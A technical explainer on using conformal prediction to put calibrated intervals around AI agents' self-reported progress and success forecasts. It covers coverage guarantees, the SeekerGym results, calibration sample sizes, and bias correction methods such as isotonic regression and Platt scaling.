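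The proof also assumes that the same process produced all n + 1 reports, so the team has to choose the model, the prompt, the settings and the definition of progress before it looks at the calibration errors. Suppose it tries two prompts on the 19 cases and keeps the one with the smaller errors. That prompt probably did better partly because of luck on those particular cases, and the luck won't carry over to the new case. Angelopoulos and colleagues set a version of this as an exercise, in which choosing the better of two models on the calibration set voids the guarantee. The team can avoid the problem by choosing the prompt on one set of cases and calibrating on another.

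Ties are likely if an agent mostly reports round numbers, but they can only raise the coverage above k/(n + 1). If every tie were broken at random, all ranks would again be equally likely. The actual interval covers every case that it would cover under that random ranking, plus any that tie with q̂ but were ranked above it. For example, if an agent is exactly right 95% of the time, a large calibration set will give a half-width of 0 at a target of 90%, and the coverage will be 95%.

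### Why the reports can be arbitrarily bad

The proof doesn't require the reports to be accurate. Less accurate reports produce larger calibration errors, which make q̂ larger and the intervals wider, but the new error is still equally likely to have any rank.

The script that always prints 0.50 is an extreme case. If true progress is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the script's absolute errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, so q̂ at 90% will be about 0.45. Every interval then runs from about 0.05 to 0.95, which gives the promised coverage but doesn't help a supervisor. As Angelopoulos and Bates stress, the guarantee holds for any score, but how useful the intervals are depends almost entirely on the score and the model behind it.

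Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested this on a different kind of numerical estimate. They asked small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to estimate orders of magnitude, such as for the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania, and to give an interval around each answer. Only about 65% of the models' 99% intervals contained the answer. Asking for a higher confidence level hardly helped. GPT-4o mini's 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals did so 64% of the time.

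Epstein and colleagues then scored each calibration question by how far the true answer lay outside the model's interval, with a negative score if it lay inside. They took the k-th smallest score by the same rule and moved both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount. Coverage on the test questions rose to about the requested level for every model. The same method could correct an agent's progress reports if it gives them as ranges.

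The result concerns older models, but the argument doesn't depend on the model. If intervals for a newer agent fall well short of their target coverage, the likely causes are non-exchangeable data, a mistake in the procedure, or an unlucky calibration set.

### A lower bound on progress

A supervisor deciding whether to stop an agent often needs to know only that at least a certain share of the work is done. A two-sided interval also guards against the agent having done more than it reported, an error that doesn't matter for this decision.

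A lower bound uses the signed error ĉ − c as the score. As before, q̂ is the k-th smallest score, and the bound is ĉ − q̂. True progress is at or above this bound exactly when ĉ − c is no larger than q̂, so by the same rank argument, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − α.

In the example, the signed errors run from −0.41 to +0.58, and the 18th smallest is +0.35. A report of 0.80 therefore means that at least 0.45 of the task is done, with 90% coverage. The lower end of the two-sided interval, 0.39, is also a valid lower bound, but the one-sided bound is always at least as high because ĉ − c is never larger than |c − ĉ|.

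The one-sided q̂ can be negative. If an agent almost always underestimates its progress, the 18th of its 19 signed errors might be −0.05, and a report of 0.80 would imply that at least 0.85 of the task is done.

An upper bound works the same way with c − ĉ as the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that one can also combine the two bounds, allowing each a miss rate of α/2. With the 19 errors and a total miss rate of 10%, each bound has to use its largest score, so the interval extends 0.58 below the report and 0.41 above it. This is wider than the symmetric interval, which extends 0.41 on both sides, but it limits false assurance, where less is done than the interval claims, to 5% of cases. The symmetric interval limits only the total miss rate, so if the agent tends to overestimate, most of the misses may be false assurance.

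### What the 90% refers to

If someone repeated the whole procedure many times, each time drawing a fresh calibration set, computing q̂ and drawing one new task, the interval around the agent's report on that task would contain the truth in at least 90% of the repetitions. Statisticians call this marginal coverage because it averages over both the calibration sets and the new tasks.

The 90% coverage is an average across tasks, so the interval for a particular task may not have a 90% chance of being right. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. If the intervals are always right for group A and always wrong for group B, the coverage is still 90%. An agent's tasks could divide in the same way, with intervals that are always right for routine bug fixes and always wrong for rare, month-long migrations. In that case, a supervisor who can see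 that the current task is a migration shouldn't rely on the 90% figure.

The stage of the task could have a similar effect. The agents in simulated homes overestimated their progress more in the last third of a run than earlier, so a single half-width computed from all stages could be too large for early reports and too small for late ones. The average is also taken over one report per new task, chosen in the same way as the reports in the calibration set, so it doesn't apply when a supervisor keeps asking until an interval looks good enough.

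*Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that, without further assumptions, no useful method can give a 90% guarantee for each individual task, except for tasks that have some chance of recurring exactly. A task seen for the first time might behave unlike anything in the calibration set, and the data can't rule this out. To keep the guarantee in every such case, the method would have to include each possible answer with probability at least 90%. Its intervals for progress would then cover at least nine tenths of the scale on average, however good the agent's reports were.

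Computing a separate q̂ for each of a few broad groups, such as bug fixes and migrations, can give each group its own guarantee. Each group then needs at least nine calibration cases of its own for a target of 90%.

### How many calibration cases are enough?

Nine calibration cases are enough for the guarantee, but it only covers the average over calibration sets. A team usually calibrates once and uses the same q̂ for hundreds of reports, so its long-run coverage depends on which cases it happened to draw. If those cases were unusually easy, q̂ will be too small for every later report.

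The size of this effect follows from the ranks too. Let F(s) be the share of all possible cases with a score of at most s, so that the long-run coverage of a fixed half-width is F(q̂). If the cases are independent and there are no ties, applying F to the n calibration scores gives n independent random numbers, spread evenly between 0 and 1. F(q̂) is the k-th smallest of them, and it is a standard result that the k-th smallest of n such numbers follows the distribution Beta(k, n + 1 − k). Its mean is k/(n + 1), in agreement with the earlier proof, and its standard deviation is

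√( k(n + 1 − k) / (n + 2) ) / (n + 1).

The formula doesn't depend on the agent or the task, so a team can calculate the spread before measuring any cases. The table shows the spread for a 90% target.

| Calibration cases n | k | Average coverage | Standard deviation | Chance that coverage is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 90.0% | 9.0 points | 23% |
| 19 | 18 | 90.0% | 6.5 points | 20% |
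| 99 | 90 | 90.0% | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 297 | 269 | 90.3% | 1.7 points | 0.3% |
| 999 | 900 | 90.0% | 0.9 points | under 0.1% |

The row for 297 cases uses the size of SeekerGym's Wikipedia calibration set. About 95% of calibration sets of this size would give long-run coverage between 87% and 93%. This range is probably a little too narrow for SeekerGym, because Kim and colleagues drew about five cases from each article, so the cases are not fully independent.

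The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of n, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. Marques F. calculates that 128 cases give a 95% probability of coverage within 5 percentage points of a 90% target, and that coming within 1 point takes 3,448. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 for most purposes. Collecting that many is easy when software can check true progress automatically, as in a simulator, but laborious when a person has to inspect every run.

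Even with 297 cases, there is about a 42% chance that coverage is somewhat below 90%, because the method aims for the target only on average. A team that wants more assurance can choose a larger k. Using the 277th smallest error instead of the 269th raises the chance of at least 90% coverage from about 58% to about 97%, but it also widens the intervals. With very few cases, even the largest error may not be enough. For n cases, it gives coverage below 90% with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first drops under 5% at n = 29. Being 95% sure of at least 90% coverage therefore requires at least 29 cases, about three times the minimum for the average guarantee. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes guarantees of this kind as an increasingly popular subject.

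A team can also check its coverage by measuring the true progress in some new tasks, but a small check is noisy. Marques F. derives the exact distribution of the share of new cases whose intervals contain the truth. With 297 calibration cases and 50 new ones, the standard deviation of that share is 4.5 points, so an observed coverage of 84% would not be a reason to suspect a mistake. With 19 calibration cases, a low result is harder to interpret because the calibration set may be unrepresentative by chance. More calibration cases would reduce that risk, but they would not help if the new tasks differed in kind from the old ones.

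## How wide are the intervals in practice?

SeekerGym appears to be the only published study that puts conformal intervals around agents' reports of their own progress. At a target coverage of 90%, Kim and colleagues found half-widths of 0.37 to 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even for the best of their six models, a report of 0.50 has an interval of about 0.12 to 0.88.

### How Kim and colleagues measured the half-widths

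The first set of documents contains 120 Wikipedia articles, eight from each of 15 topics such as mammals, baseball and Indian cinema. The second contains 80 survey papers on machine learning, ten from each of eight areas. The surveys are about twice as long, with a median of 102 passages compared with 46 for the articles.

In the search task, an agent gets ten rounds of up to ten queries each. The best approaches found 42.5% of the passages in the Wikipedia articles and 29.2% in the surveys. On Wikipedia, the article accounted for 71% of the variance in the share of passages found, and the model for about 2%. So a supervisor who knows which model ran and that it used all its queries still knows little about how much it found, and needs an estimate for that particular search.

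Kim and colleagues tested the estimates on partial collections. For a Wikipedia article with N passages, they divided the possible numbers of missing passages, from 0 to N − 1, into bands of ten, drew one number from each band, and removed that many passages at random. An article with 30 passages gives three collections, missing 0–9, 10–19 and 20–29 passages. For the surveys, they used bands of 15. This produced 595 collections from Wikipedia and 578 from the surveys.

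They give three reasons for this design. First, every model judges the same collections, so a model that searches well gets no advantage when it estimates. Second, the collections range from nearly empty to complete, whereas real agents find the easy passages first and then stall, which would leave few nearly complete collections. Third, standard conformal methods rely on exchangeability, and Lin and colleagues note that these methods don't directly cover agents' trajectories, in which each step depends on the whole history. Because the collections are artificial, the half-widths may not apply to live searches.

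For each collection, the model saw the topic, the article's opening summary, and the passages in their original order with their section names. Kim and colleagues also told it how many passages the collection contained, but not how many were in the document. They asked it to give the fraction of the document's passages that were in the collection, from 0 (essentially none) to 1 (all or almost all), and to use the full range where appropriate.

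Half of the collections were used for calibration and half for testing (297 and 298 for Wikipedia). The half-widths hardly changed across different random splits, with a standard deviation of at most 0.011.

### The six models

| Model | q̂, Wikipedia | R², Wikipedia | q̂, surveys | R², surveys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.378 | 0.426 | 0.367 | 0.453 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 0.462 | 0.077 | 0.477 | 0.044 |
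| GPT-4o-mini | 0.514 | −0.131 | 0.525 | −0.214 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 0.560 | −0.529 | 0.557 | −0.434 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.573 | −0.378 | 0.560 | −0.350 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 0.742 | −1.553 | 0.724 | −1.408 |

R² compares a model's squared errors with those of someone who gives the average true value, c̄, every time:

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

A perfect model scores 1, and one that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0. Four of the six models score below 0 on both sets of documents, so their raw reports were less accurate than that constant guess. On Wikipedia, the typical (root mean square) error in reported progress was about 0.22 for GPT-oss-120b and about 0.46 for Gemini-2.0-Flash.

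A model with a better R² doesn't always have a narrower interval. On Wikipedia, Nemotron has a better R² than Qwen but a slightly wider interval. R² depends on all the errors, whereas the interval's half-width depends only on their 90th percentile, so a model with a few more large errors can have a worse R² but a narrower interval.

All six models overestimated when they had almost nothing. Some of this is unavoidable, because a model that holds 2% of the passages can underestimate by at most 0.02. A script that always prints 0.50 would look just as optimistic at this stage. The differences between the models are more informative:

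- Gemini-2.0-Flash often reported a nearly complete collection when most of the passages were missing.
- GPT-4o-mini rarely reported a nearly complete collection, even when hardly anything was missing.
- Qwen recognised nearly complete collections but overestimated the ones in the middle.
- Nemotron shared the general tendency to overestimate partial collections, and Kim and colleagues describe nothing else distinctive about it.
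- The two GPT-oss models stayed closest to the truth throughout.

Because these errors follow a pattern, correcting for bias before calibrating might narrow some of the intervals.

Kim and colleagues conclude that larger reasoning models need the least correction. Curation Labs, which announced SeekerGym as its joint paper with Google DeepMind, takes this as a hint that scale brings some self-awareness. The table supports that idea weakly at best. GPT-oss-120b had narrower intervals than its smaller sibling. But Qwen, a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, nearly twice as many as GPT-oss-120b, had wider intervals than GPT-4o-mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering.

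### Do the reports beat a constant guess?

Kim and colleagues don't compare their half-widths with those of a trivial guess, but the comparison is easy to calculate from their sampling method. Taking one collection from each band spreads true completeness almost evenly between 0 and 1, so the script that always prints 0.50 needs the half-width of about 0.45 calculated earlier. (The last band is often incomplete, which adds some extra, nearly empty collections and may push the figure up to about 0.47.)

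Only GPT-oss-120b needs clearly narrower intervals than the script, which doesn't use the passages. GPT-oss-20b needs intervals roughly as wide as the script's, and the other four models need wider ones. GPT-oss-20b's small positive R² is consistent with this, since its errors are slightly smaller on average than those of a constant prediction, but its largest errors are about as large.

The figure of 0.45 is specific to SeekerGym. If an agent's runs all end with between 80% and 100% of the work done, a script that always answers 0.90 needs a half-width of at most 0.10, so an agent with a half-width of 0.20 would do worse than the script. Anyone who publishes a half-width should therefore also give the half-width for a constant answer on the same cases, which takes a minute to compute.

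A slightly better script could use the number of passages in the collection, which the prompt states, so that only the total is unknown. For Wikipedia, it could divide the count by 46, the median length, and report 1 whenever the result is higher than 1. For the half of the articles that have between 39 and 54 passages, the error never exceeds about 0.15. If the lengths are roughly normally distributed, the half-width over all the articles would be around 0.2, or about half of GPT-oss-120b's. It would be somewhat wider for the surveys because their lengths vary more.

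This comparison is a bit unfair, since the script was given the typical length and the models weren't. But it suggests that much of the width in the table comes from uncertainty about how finely a document is divided, rather than from failing to notice what is missing. An expert might see that the collection has nothing on breeding, for example, but not know whether the article spends two passages on it or twelve. The counting script can't be used in an open-ended search, because nobody knows the typical total.

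### What cutting the intervals does to their width

An interval with a half-width of 0.742 would be 1.48 wide, which is wider than the whole scale. Once the interval is cut to fit the scale, its width depends on the report.

| Report | GPT-oss-120b | GPT-oss-20b | Gemini-2.0-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 to 0.48 | 0 to 0.56 | 0 to 0.84 |
| 0.50 | 0.12 to 0.88 | 0.04 to 0.96 | 0 to 1 |
| 0.90 | 0.52 to 1 | 0.44 to 1 | 0.16 to 1 |
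| 1.00 | 0.62 to 1 | 0.54 to 1 | 0.26 to 1 |

Reports near either end of the scale get the narrowest intervals. For Gemini-2.0-Flash, any report between 0.26 and 0.74 gets an interval that covers the whole scale, so the supervisor learns nothing from it. GPT-oss-120b's intervals are never wider than 0.76.

Cutting intervals off at the ends of the scale also makes half-widths a less reliable way to compare a model with the constant guess. The script that makes the constant guess has an interval 0.90 wide every time. A model with the same half-width of 0.45, but with reports spread evenly over the scale, would have intervals averaging only about 0.70 wide after cutting.

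If the reports were unrelated to the truth and true completeness were spread evenly over the scale, an interval covering 60% of the scale would contain the truth 60% of the time, so 90% coverage would require an average width of 0.90. If the cut intervals reach 90% coverage with a lower average width, the reports must contain some information. Gemini-2.0-Flash might pass this test despite its very poor R², because its many reports near 1 get intervals only about 0.75 wide. Kim and colleagues publish the half-widths but not the widths after cutting, so the result is known only for GPT-oss-120b, which passes because its widest possible interval is below 0.90.

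### How much completeness can a report certify?

SeekerGym includes a stopping rule based on these intervals. The user chooses a threshold δ, the smallest share of the material that would be acceptable, and the search ends once

ĉ − q̂ ≥ δ.

The agent stops when the lower end of its interval reaches the threshold. It can't report progress above 1, so the lower end can't exceed 1 − q̂. On Wikipedia, this maximum is 0.62 for GPT-oss-120b, 0.54 for GPT-oss-20b, 0.49 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.44 for Qwen, 0.43 for Nemotron and 0.26 for Gemini-2.0-Flash.

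A user who wants at least 80% of the relevant passages can't use the rule with any of these models. Certifying 80% requires a half-width of 0.20 or less, and the narrowest one measured is about twice that. Every search would therefore continue until the queries ran out, even if the agent had found everything and correctly said so.

With a threshold of 0.5, only the two GPT-oss models could stop, and GPT-oss-120b would have to report at least 0.88. Even the best approaches found less than half of the passages on average, so the rule would stop a typical search only if the agent had badly overestimated its progress. If an agent had found 42% of the passages and reported 0.42, the lower end of its interval would be 0.04.

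Kim and colleagues tested the estimates on fixed collections and haven't tried the rule in live searches. The guarantee also applies only to a single report, so it doesn't cover an agent that checks the rule after every round.

A one-sided bound based on the signed error could raise the ceiling for a model whose largest errors are mostly underestimates. GPT-4o-mini looks like the best candidate, but it rarely reports values near 1, so it would rarely get close to its new ceiling.

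The lower end of an interval should also be higher than the bound available without a report. In SeekerGym, about 90% of the collections contain more than 10% of the passages, so "at least 10%" is a valid 90% bound even without a report. GPT-oss-120b's interval has a lower end above 10% only when the report is above 0.48, and Gemini-2.0-Flash's only when the report is above 0.84.

Likewise, no upper bound can be lower than q̂. Even if GPT-oss-120b reports 0, a user who suspects that a search is failing can't confirm from the report that the agent has found less than 38% of the material.

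Curation Labs illustrates what calibration offers with an interval from 35% to 55% at 90% confidence, which it rightly says a person can act on. That interval has a half-width of 0.10, but the narrowest one in the paper has a half-width of 0.367. With the best model, the Wikipedia interval around a report of 0.45 runs from 0.07 to 0.83.

### Why coverage doesn't measure usefulness

After calibration, all six models reached the 90% target, so coverage can't distinguish GPT-oss-120b from Gemini-2.0-Flash, or either from the constant script.

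Width alone is not a good measure of an interval, because a method can always produce narrower intervals by missing the true value more often. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) shows this trade-off for a different kind of numerical estimate, the scores that language models give when they judge texts. It compared several conformal methods at a 90% coverage target. The methods that reached the target most consistently had the widest intervals, while some of the methods with narrower intervals often had coverage below 85%.

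The interval score combines width and coverage. For each case, it is the width of the interval plus 2/α times the distance by which the interval misses the truth, and lower is better. At a 90% target, α is 0.1, so missing by 0.01 adds as much to the score as 0.20 of extra width. An interval that always runs from 0 to 1 scores 1. The constant script in SeekerGym would score about 0.95, with 0.90 for the width and 0.05 for the misses. Intervals around progress reports are worth having only if their average score is well below 0.95. Kim and colleagues don't give interval scores, so it isn't known how far below 0.95 even GPT-oss-120b scores.

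The nearest related work, *TokenCast*, reports all three measures, but for token use rather than progress. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a small statistical model on records of past runs to forecast how many tokens an agent will use, and calibrated the model's intervals on separate tasks. For comparison, they also asked the agents for their own 5th and 95th percentile estimates. The results below come from repeated runs of the same tasks.

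| Forecast | Coverage (%) | Average width (tokens) | Interval score (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, before starting | 52.7 | 354,000 | 3,335,000 |
| TokenCast, before starting | 82.0 | 753,000 | 1,548,000 |
| Agent, during the run | 77.0 | 232,000 | 942,000 |
| TokenCast, during the run | 91.2 | 379,000 | 574,000 |

The agents' intervals were much narrower at both points, but they missed so often, and by so much, that their interval scores were far worse. Ouyang and colleagues also had trouble at the start of a task, where the coverage of their calibrated intervals fell eight points short of the target. During the run, they reached the target with intervals half as wide because part of the cost was already known.

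### Would newer models do better?

The models in SeekerGym are well behind those in use in December 2026. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash were already old when the paper appeared in April, and Kim and colleagues chose small commercial models to keep the cost down. The half-widths for today's agents could be much smaller, but nobody seems to have repeated the measurement with current models or published another conformal study of progress reports.

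Studies of newer models show that large errors persist. In the simulated homes, Yang and colleagues found average overestimates of up to 22 percentage points late in a run. But an average doesn't determine the interval's half-width, q̂, which depends on the largest errors. If 90% of the errors are no larger than q̂ and the rest are no larger than 1, an average of 0.22 implies only that q̂ is at least 0.13.

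Self-scores at the end of a task give a better idea of the largest errors. In one of their preliminary experiments, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had coding agents rebuild programs from a compiled version and its documentation. The agents scored their own work from 0 to 100 without seeing the tests that determined the true score. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by 20 points on average, and their self-scores had little correlation with the true scores.

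The two newer agents in that experiment erred in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol usually overestimated, and on several runs it scored itself in the mid-90s when the true score was below 50. If more than a tenth of its runs were like that, its half-width would be above 0.45, no better than the constant guess in SeekerGym. On one program, the PHP source code, both agents guessed about 70 when their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

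Claude Opus 5 mostly underestimated the share of hidden tests it passed, typically by more than 10 points. It passed 96.8% of them on its first attempt, so a constant estimate of 97% would probably have been closer on most runs.

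## How is systematic bias measured and corrected?

Most of Claude Opus 5's errors in that experiment were in the same direction, so adding a fixed number of points to each self-score would probably have made the scores more accurate. Bias is the part of the error that a team can predict from past cases. If the team removes it before computing an interval, the interval only has to cover the remaining error.

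### Finding the bias

The usual first step is to plot past cases with reported progress on the horizontal axis and true progress on the vertical axis, and to draw a diagonal line where the two are equal. If the points form a band below the diagonal and parallel to it, the agent overestimates by about the same amount at every level of reported progress. If the band crosses the diagonal and is less steep, high reports are too high and low reports are too low. Two bands, one on each side of the diagonal, suggest that the cases mix two kinds of task with opposite biases.

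Kim and colleagues plot true progress on the horizontal axis, which shows how each model behaves when it has found very little. A plot used to design a correction should have reported progress on that axis instead, because a supervisor knows the report but not the true progress. The choice can change the measured bias. Suppose an agent always reports 0.50, and true progress is 0.30 in half the cases and 0.70 in the rest. Grouping the cases by true progress gives a bias of +0.20 in one group and −0.20 in the other, but grouping them by report gives no bias, so no correction is needed.

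The next step is to average the signed error by stage, task type and model. A correction can only use groups that the supervisor can identify when the report arrives. For example, the supervisor can't tell where the last third of a run begins until the run has ended, so a live correction needs a substitute, such as the number of steps taken or the share of the budget used.

Each average also needs a margin of error, and this is easy to get wrong. Suppose 100 reports have an average signed error of +0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The ordinary standard error is 0.25/√100 = 0.025, which gives a 95% interval for the bias of +0.03 to +0.13. But if the reports came from 20 tasks with five reports each, and errors within a task tend to be similar, there are far fewer than 100 independent pieces of evidence. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the clustered standard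 error, which in this setting is

SE = √( s²/n + (1/n²) Σₜ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ (eₜᵢ − ē)(eₜⱼ − ē) ).

Here, s is the standard deviation of the errors, n is the number of reports, eₜᵢ is the error of report i on task t, and ē is the average error. The second term is large when errors from the same task fall on the same side of the average. With a correlation of 0.8 between errors on the same task, the standard error in the example doubles to 0.051. The interval becomes −0.02 to +0.18, so the agent may have no bias.

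Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on a reading benchmark with several questions about each passage. Repeated attempts at the same task can also make the ordinary standard error too small. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) scored 3,600 attempts at only 15 tasks, so they clustered their statistical comparisons by task.

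A simpler method is to average the errors within each task and treat each task as one observation. This also stops long runs from dominating, since a run with 15 reports would otherwise count five times as much as a run with three. Yang and colleagues weighted tasks equally in this way when they computed ECE.

When two models attempt the same tasks, comparing their errors task by task gives a more precise estimate of the difference in their bias. If each model's estimated bias has a standard error of 0.05 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, the standard error of the difference is 0.05, compared with 0.07 for separate sets of tasks. Splitting the data too finely can produce false findings of bias. Three stages, four task types and five models make 60 groups, and about three of their 95% intervals would exclude zero by chance even if no group had any bias.

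### Correcting a fraction

The simplest correction subtracts the average signed error b from every report:

c̃ = ĉ − b.

Suppose an agent's errors are spread evenly between +0.10 and +0.30. Ninety percent of them are no larger than 0.28, so a symmetric interval needs a half-width of 0.28. Subtracting the bias of 0.20 leaves errors between −0.10 and +0.10. Ninety percent of those are within 0.09 of zero, so the half-width falls to 0.09. For a report of 0.80, the interval narrows from between 0.52 and 1 to between 0.51 and 0.69.

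In practice, the team has to estimate the bias. With 20 past cases, the standard error would be about 0.013, and an error of that size would raise the half-width only to about 0.093.

Separate lower and upper conformal bounds, computed from signed errors, remove a constant bias without an explicit correction. In this example, 5% of the errors are below +0.11 and 5% are above +0.29, so the interval runs from ĉ − 0.29 to ĉ − 0.11, which is again 0.51 to 0.69 for a report of 0.80. A team may not need a separate correction if the bias is roughly constant and it has at least 19 calibration cases.

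Linear regression handles a bias that changes steadily with the report. It fits the line that minimises the squared error:

c̃ = c̄ + s(ĉ − m), where s = Cov(c, ĉ) / Var(ĉ).

Here c̄ is the average true progress and m is the average reported progress. If c̄ is 0.50, m is 0.60 and the slope s is 0.5, a report of 0.90 becomes 0.65 and a report of 0.20 becomes 0.30. The line lowers high reports and raises low ones because reports this noisy exaggerate the differences between cases. With either of these corrections, the team has to clip results to the range from 0 to 1.

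Isotonic regression makes a weaker assumption, that a higher report never means lower progress on average. Among all functions θ that never decrease, it chooses the one that minimises

Σᵢ (cᵢ − θ(ĉᵢ))².

Isotonic regression sorts the cases by report. Wherever two neighbours have true values in decreasing order, it replaces both values with their average, and it repeats this until no such pairs remain. For example, suppose reports of 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 had true values of 0.20, 0.45, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.90. The second and third values are in decreasing order, so both become 0.40. A new report of 0.8 then becomes 0.50, and reports of 0.5 and 0.6 both become 0.40.

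The result is a step function, which can follow a bias of almost any shape but needs more data than a line. According to *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024), each step typically averages on the order of n^(2/3) of the n calibration cases. That is about 45 cases for a set the size of SeekerGym's Wikipedia calibration set, so the function would have only a handful of steps.

A linear correction might greatly improve the reports of some of SeekerGym's models. Four of the six had a negative R², which means their reports did worse than a constant guess. A fitted line can't do worse than a constant guess on the cases used to fit it. The published R² values use the raw reports, so they don't show how informative the reports would be after correction.

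### When the biases cancel out

Now suppose the errors average +0.20 on half the tasks and −0.20 on the other half, with the same spread of 0.10 in each half. The overall bias is zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing and the half-width stays at 0.28. Separate lower and upper bounds don't help, since 5% of the errors are below −0.28 and 5% are above +0.28. Linear and isotonic regression use only the report, so they can't correct the two biases unless the two kinds of task can be told apart from the report.

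If the team can tell the two kinds of task apart, for instance because one is bug fixes and the other is migrations, it can subtract 0.20 from the reports for the first kind and add 0.20 to the reports for the second. The half-width then falls to 0.09 for both.

Classifier researchers call the equivalent problem with probabilities the grouping loss. *Beyond calibration* (2022) measured it in image and text classifiers and found that models whose confidence was right on average could still be systematically overconfident for some groups and underconfident for others. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) studied the same problem in language models.

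One remedy is to fit a separate correction to each group of similar cases. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes this for code revision, grouping cases by the content of the input and output and by the model's stated confidence. Each correction is then based on fewer cases, so a team with 60 past tasks can probably use two or three groups but not twenty.

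### Why the correction needs its own data

The team can apply the conformal procedure to the corrected report as it would to any other, with |c − c̃| as the nonconformity score. As with the choice of prompt, the guarantee holds as long as the team fits the correction on different cases from those it uses to set the half-width.

A correction fitted on the calibration cases has adapted to their errors but not to the error in a new case, so intervals based on the calibration errors that remain after correction can be too narrow. With isotonic regression, for example, if ten past cases have different reports and their true values rise with the reports, the fitted step function passes through every point. All ten errors are then zero, so the half-width is zero, and each interval is a single number that will almost always miss the true value.

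Reusing the same cases to fit and test a correction does less harm when the correction is simple. With 19 cases, subtracting a mean computed from those cases makes the remaining errors look about 5% smaller than they would be on new tasks. With 297 cases, the difference is about 0.3%. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) measured the effect in image classification, where reusing a large calibration set lowered coverage from 90.12% to 89.94% and splitting the data removed the loss.

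More flexible corrections carry a greater risk of overfitting. *Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (2026) fitted the shape of a multidimensional prediction region to past data. Coverage could fall below the 90% target when the paper used the same data to set the region's size, but stayed close to 90% when it used a separate calibration set.

A team with 100 measured runs might use 30 to fit a mean or a line and the other 70 for calibration. All reports from one task should stay on the same side of the split, since errors within a task are similar.

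### Correcting a probability

Subtracting a mean is awkward for success forecasts, because it can turn a low forecast into a negative probability. Platt scaling avoids this by working with log-odds:

p̃ = σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The team chooses a and b by logistic regression on past forecasts and their outcomes. The slope a stretches or compresses the forecasts, and b shifts them all up or down. With a = 1 and b = −1.61, for example, a forecast of 73% becomes 35%, 95% becomes 79% and 50% becomes 17%. Forecasts of exactly 0 or 1 have infinite log-odds, so the team must first move them slightly inwards.

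Temperature scaling is a common alternative that divides the log-odds by a single number T, without adding a shift. It can pull overconfident forecasts towards 50% but never past it. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, proves that it therefore can't calibrate a model that is always more than 50% confident but right less than half the time. The small model Gemma3-1B answered 25.5% of a set of science questions correctly, with an ECE of 0.687. Temperature scaling lowered the ECE to 0.262 and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. Coding agents can also have forecasts well above 50% and success rates well below it.

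### Overconfident coding agents

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* tested such forecasts on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which newer models have since replaced, each attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read and search the code but couldn't run the tests.

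In one condition, the second agent saw the finished patch and judged whether it was correct. In another, the agent was told to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved | Average forecast, standard review | ECE, standard → bug-finding | AUROC, standard → bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.42 → 0.30 | 0.58 → 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.66 → 0.53 | 0.51 → 0.57 |
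| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.37 → 0.24 | 0.55 → 0.64 |

The errors were mostly overestimates. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for successful attempts were below 30%.

The bug-finding instruction improved calibration for all three models. The agent might have found real bugs and lowered its forecasts for the patches that had them, or it might have lowered its forecasts for every patch, which also reduces expected calibration error (ECE) when most attempts fail.

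For GPT-5.2-Codex, the second explanation fits. The instruction lowered its forecasts by 11 points for working patches and 12 points for broken ones, much as subtracting a constant would have done. The reductions were 5 and 18 points for Gemini and 8 and 16 for Claude, which suggests that these reviews did find some real faults, though with only 100 tasks, neither model's difference was statistically significant. The standard reviewer gave 85% to one broken patch, a one-line addition that looked reasonable. The bug-finding reviewer noticed that a later function would still leave out the new field, and gave it 25%.

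Platt scaling cut the ECE of GPT's standard reviews from 0.42 to 0.01, a much larger improvement than the bug-finding instruction made. It also didn't need the extra review, which raised the cost per task from $0.23 to $0.52. But the AUROC stayed near 0.58, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.70, so the forecasts may have been no better than guessing at telling working patches from broken ones.

An ECE of 0.01 is therefore less impressive than it looks, because forecasting 35% for every task would give an ECE of 0 on these tasks without any review of the code. The ECE would probably also be higher on new tasks. The success rate over 100 new tasks would have a standard error of about 5 points, so even a well-calibrated forecaster would usually have an ECE above 0.01.

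The study also collected forecasts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each run. Claude's average forecast fell from 58% to 37% to 17%, so its bias changed from +31 points to −10. GPT's fell from 67% to 47%. A falling forecast was not a reliable warning of failure, because the averages for successful and failed runs stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. Claude's forecasts fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed runs (38 points).

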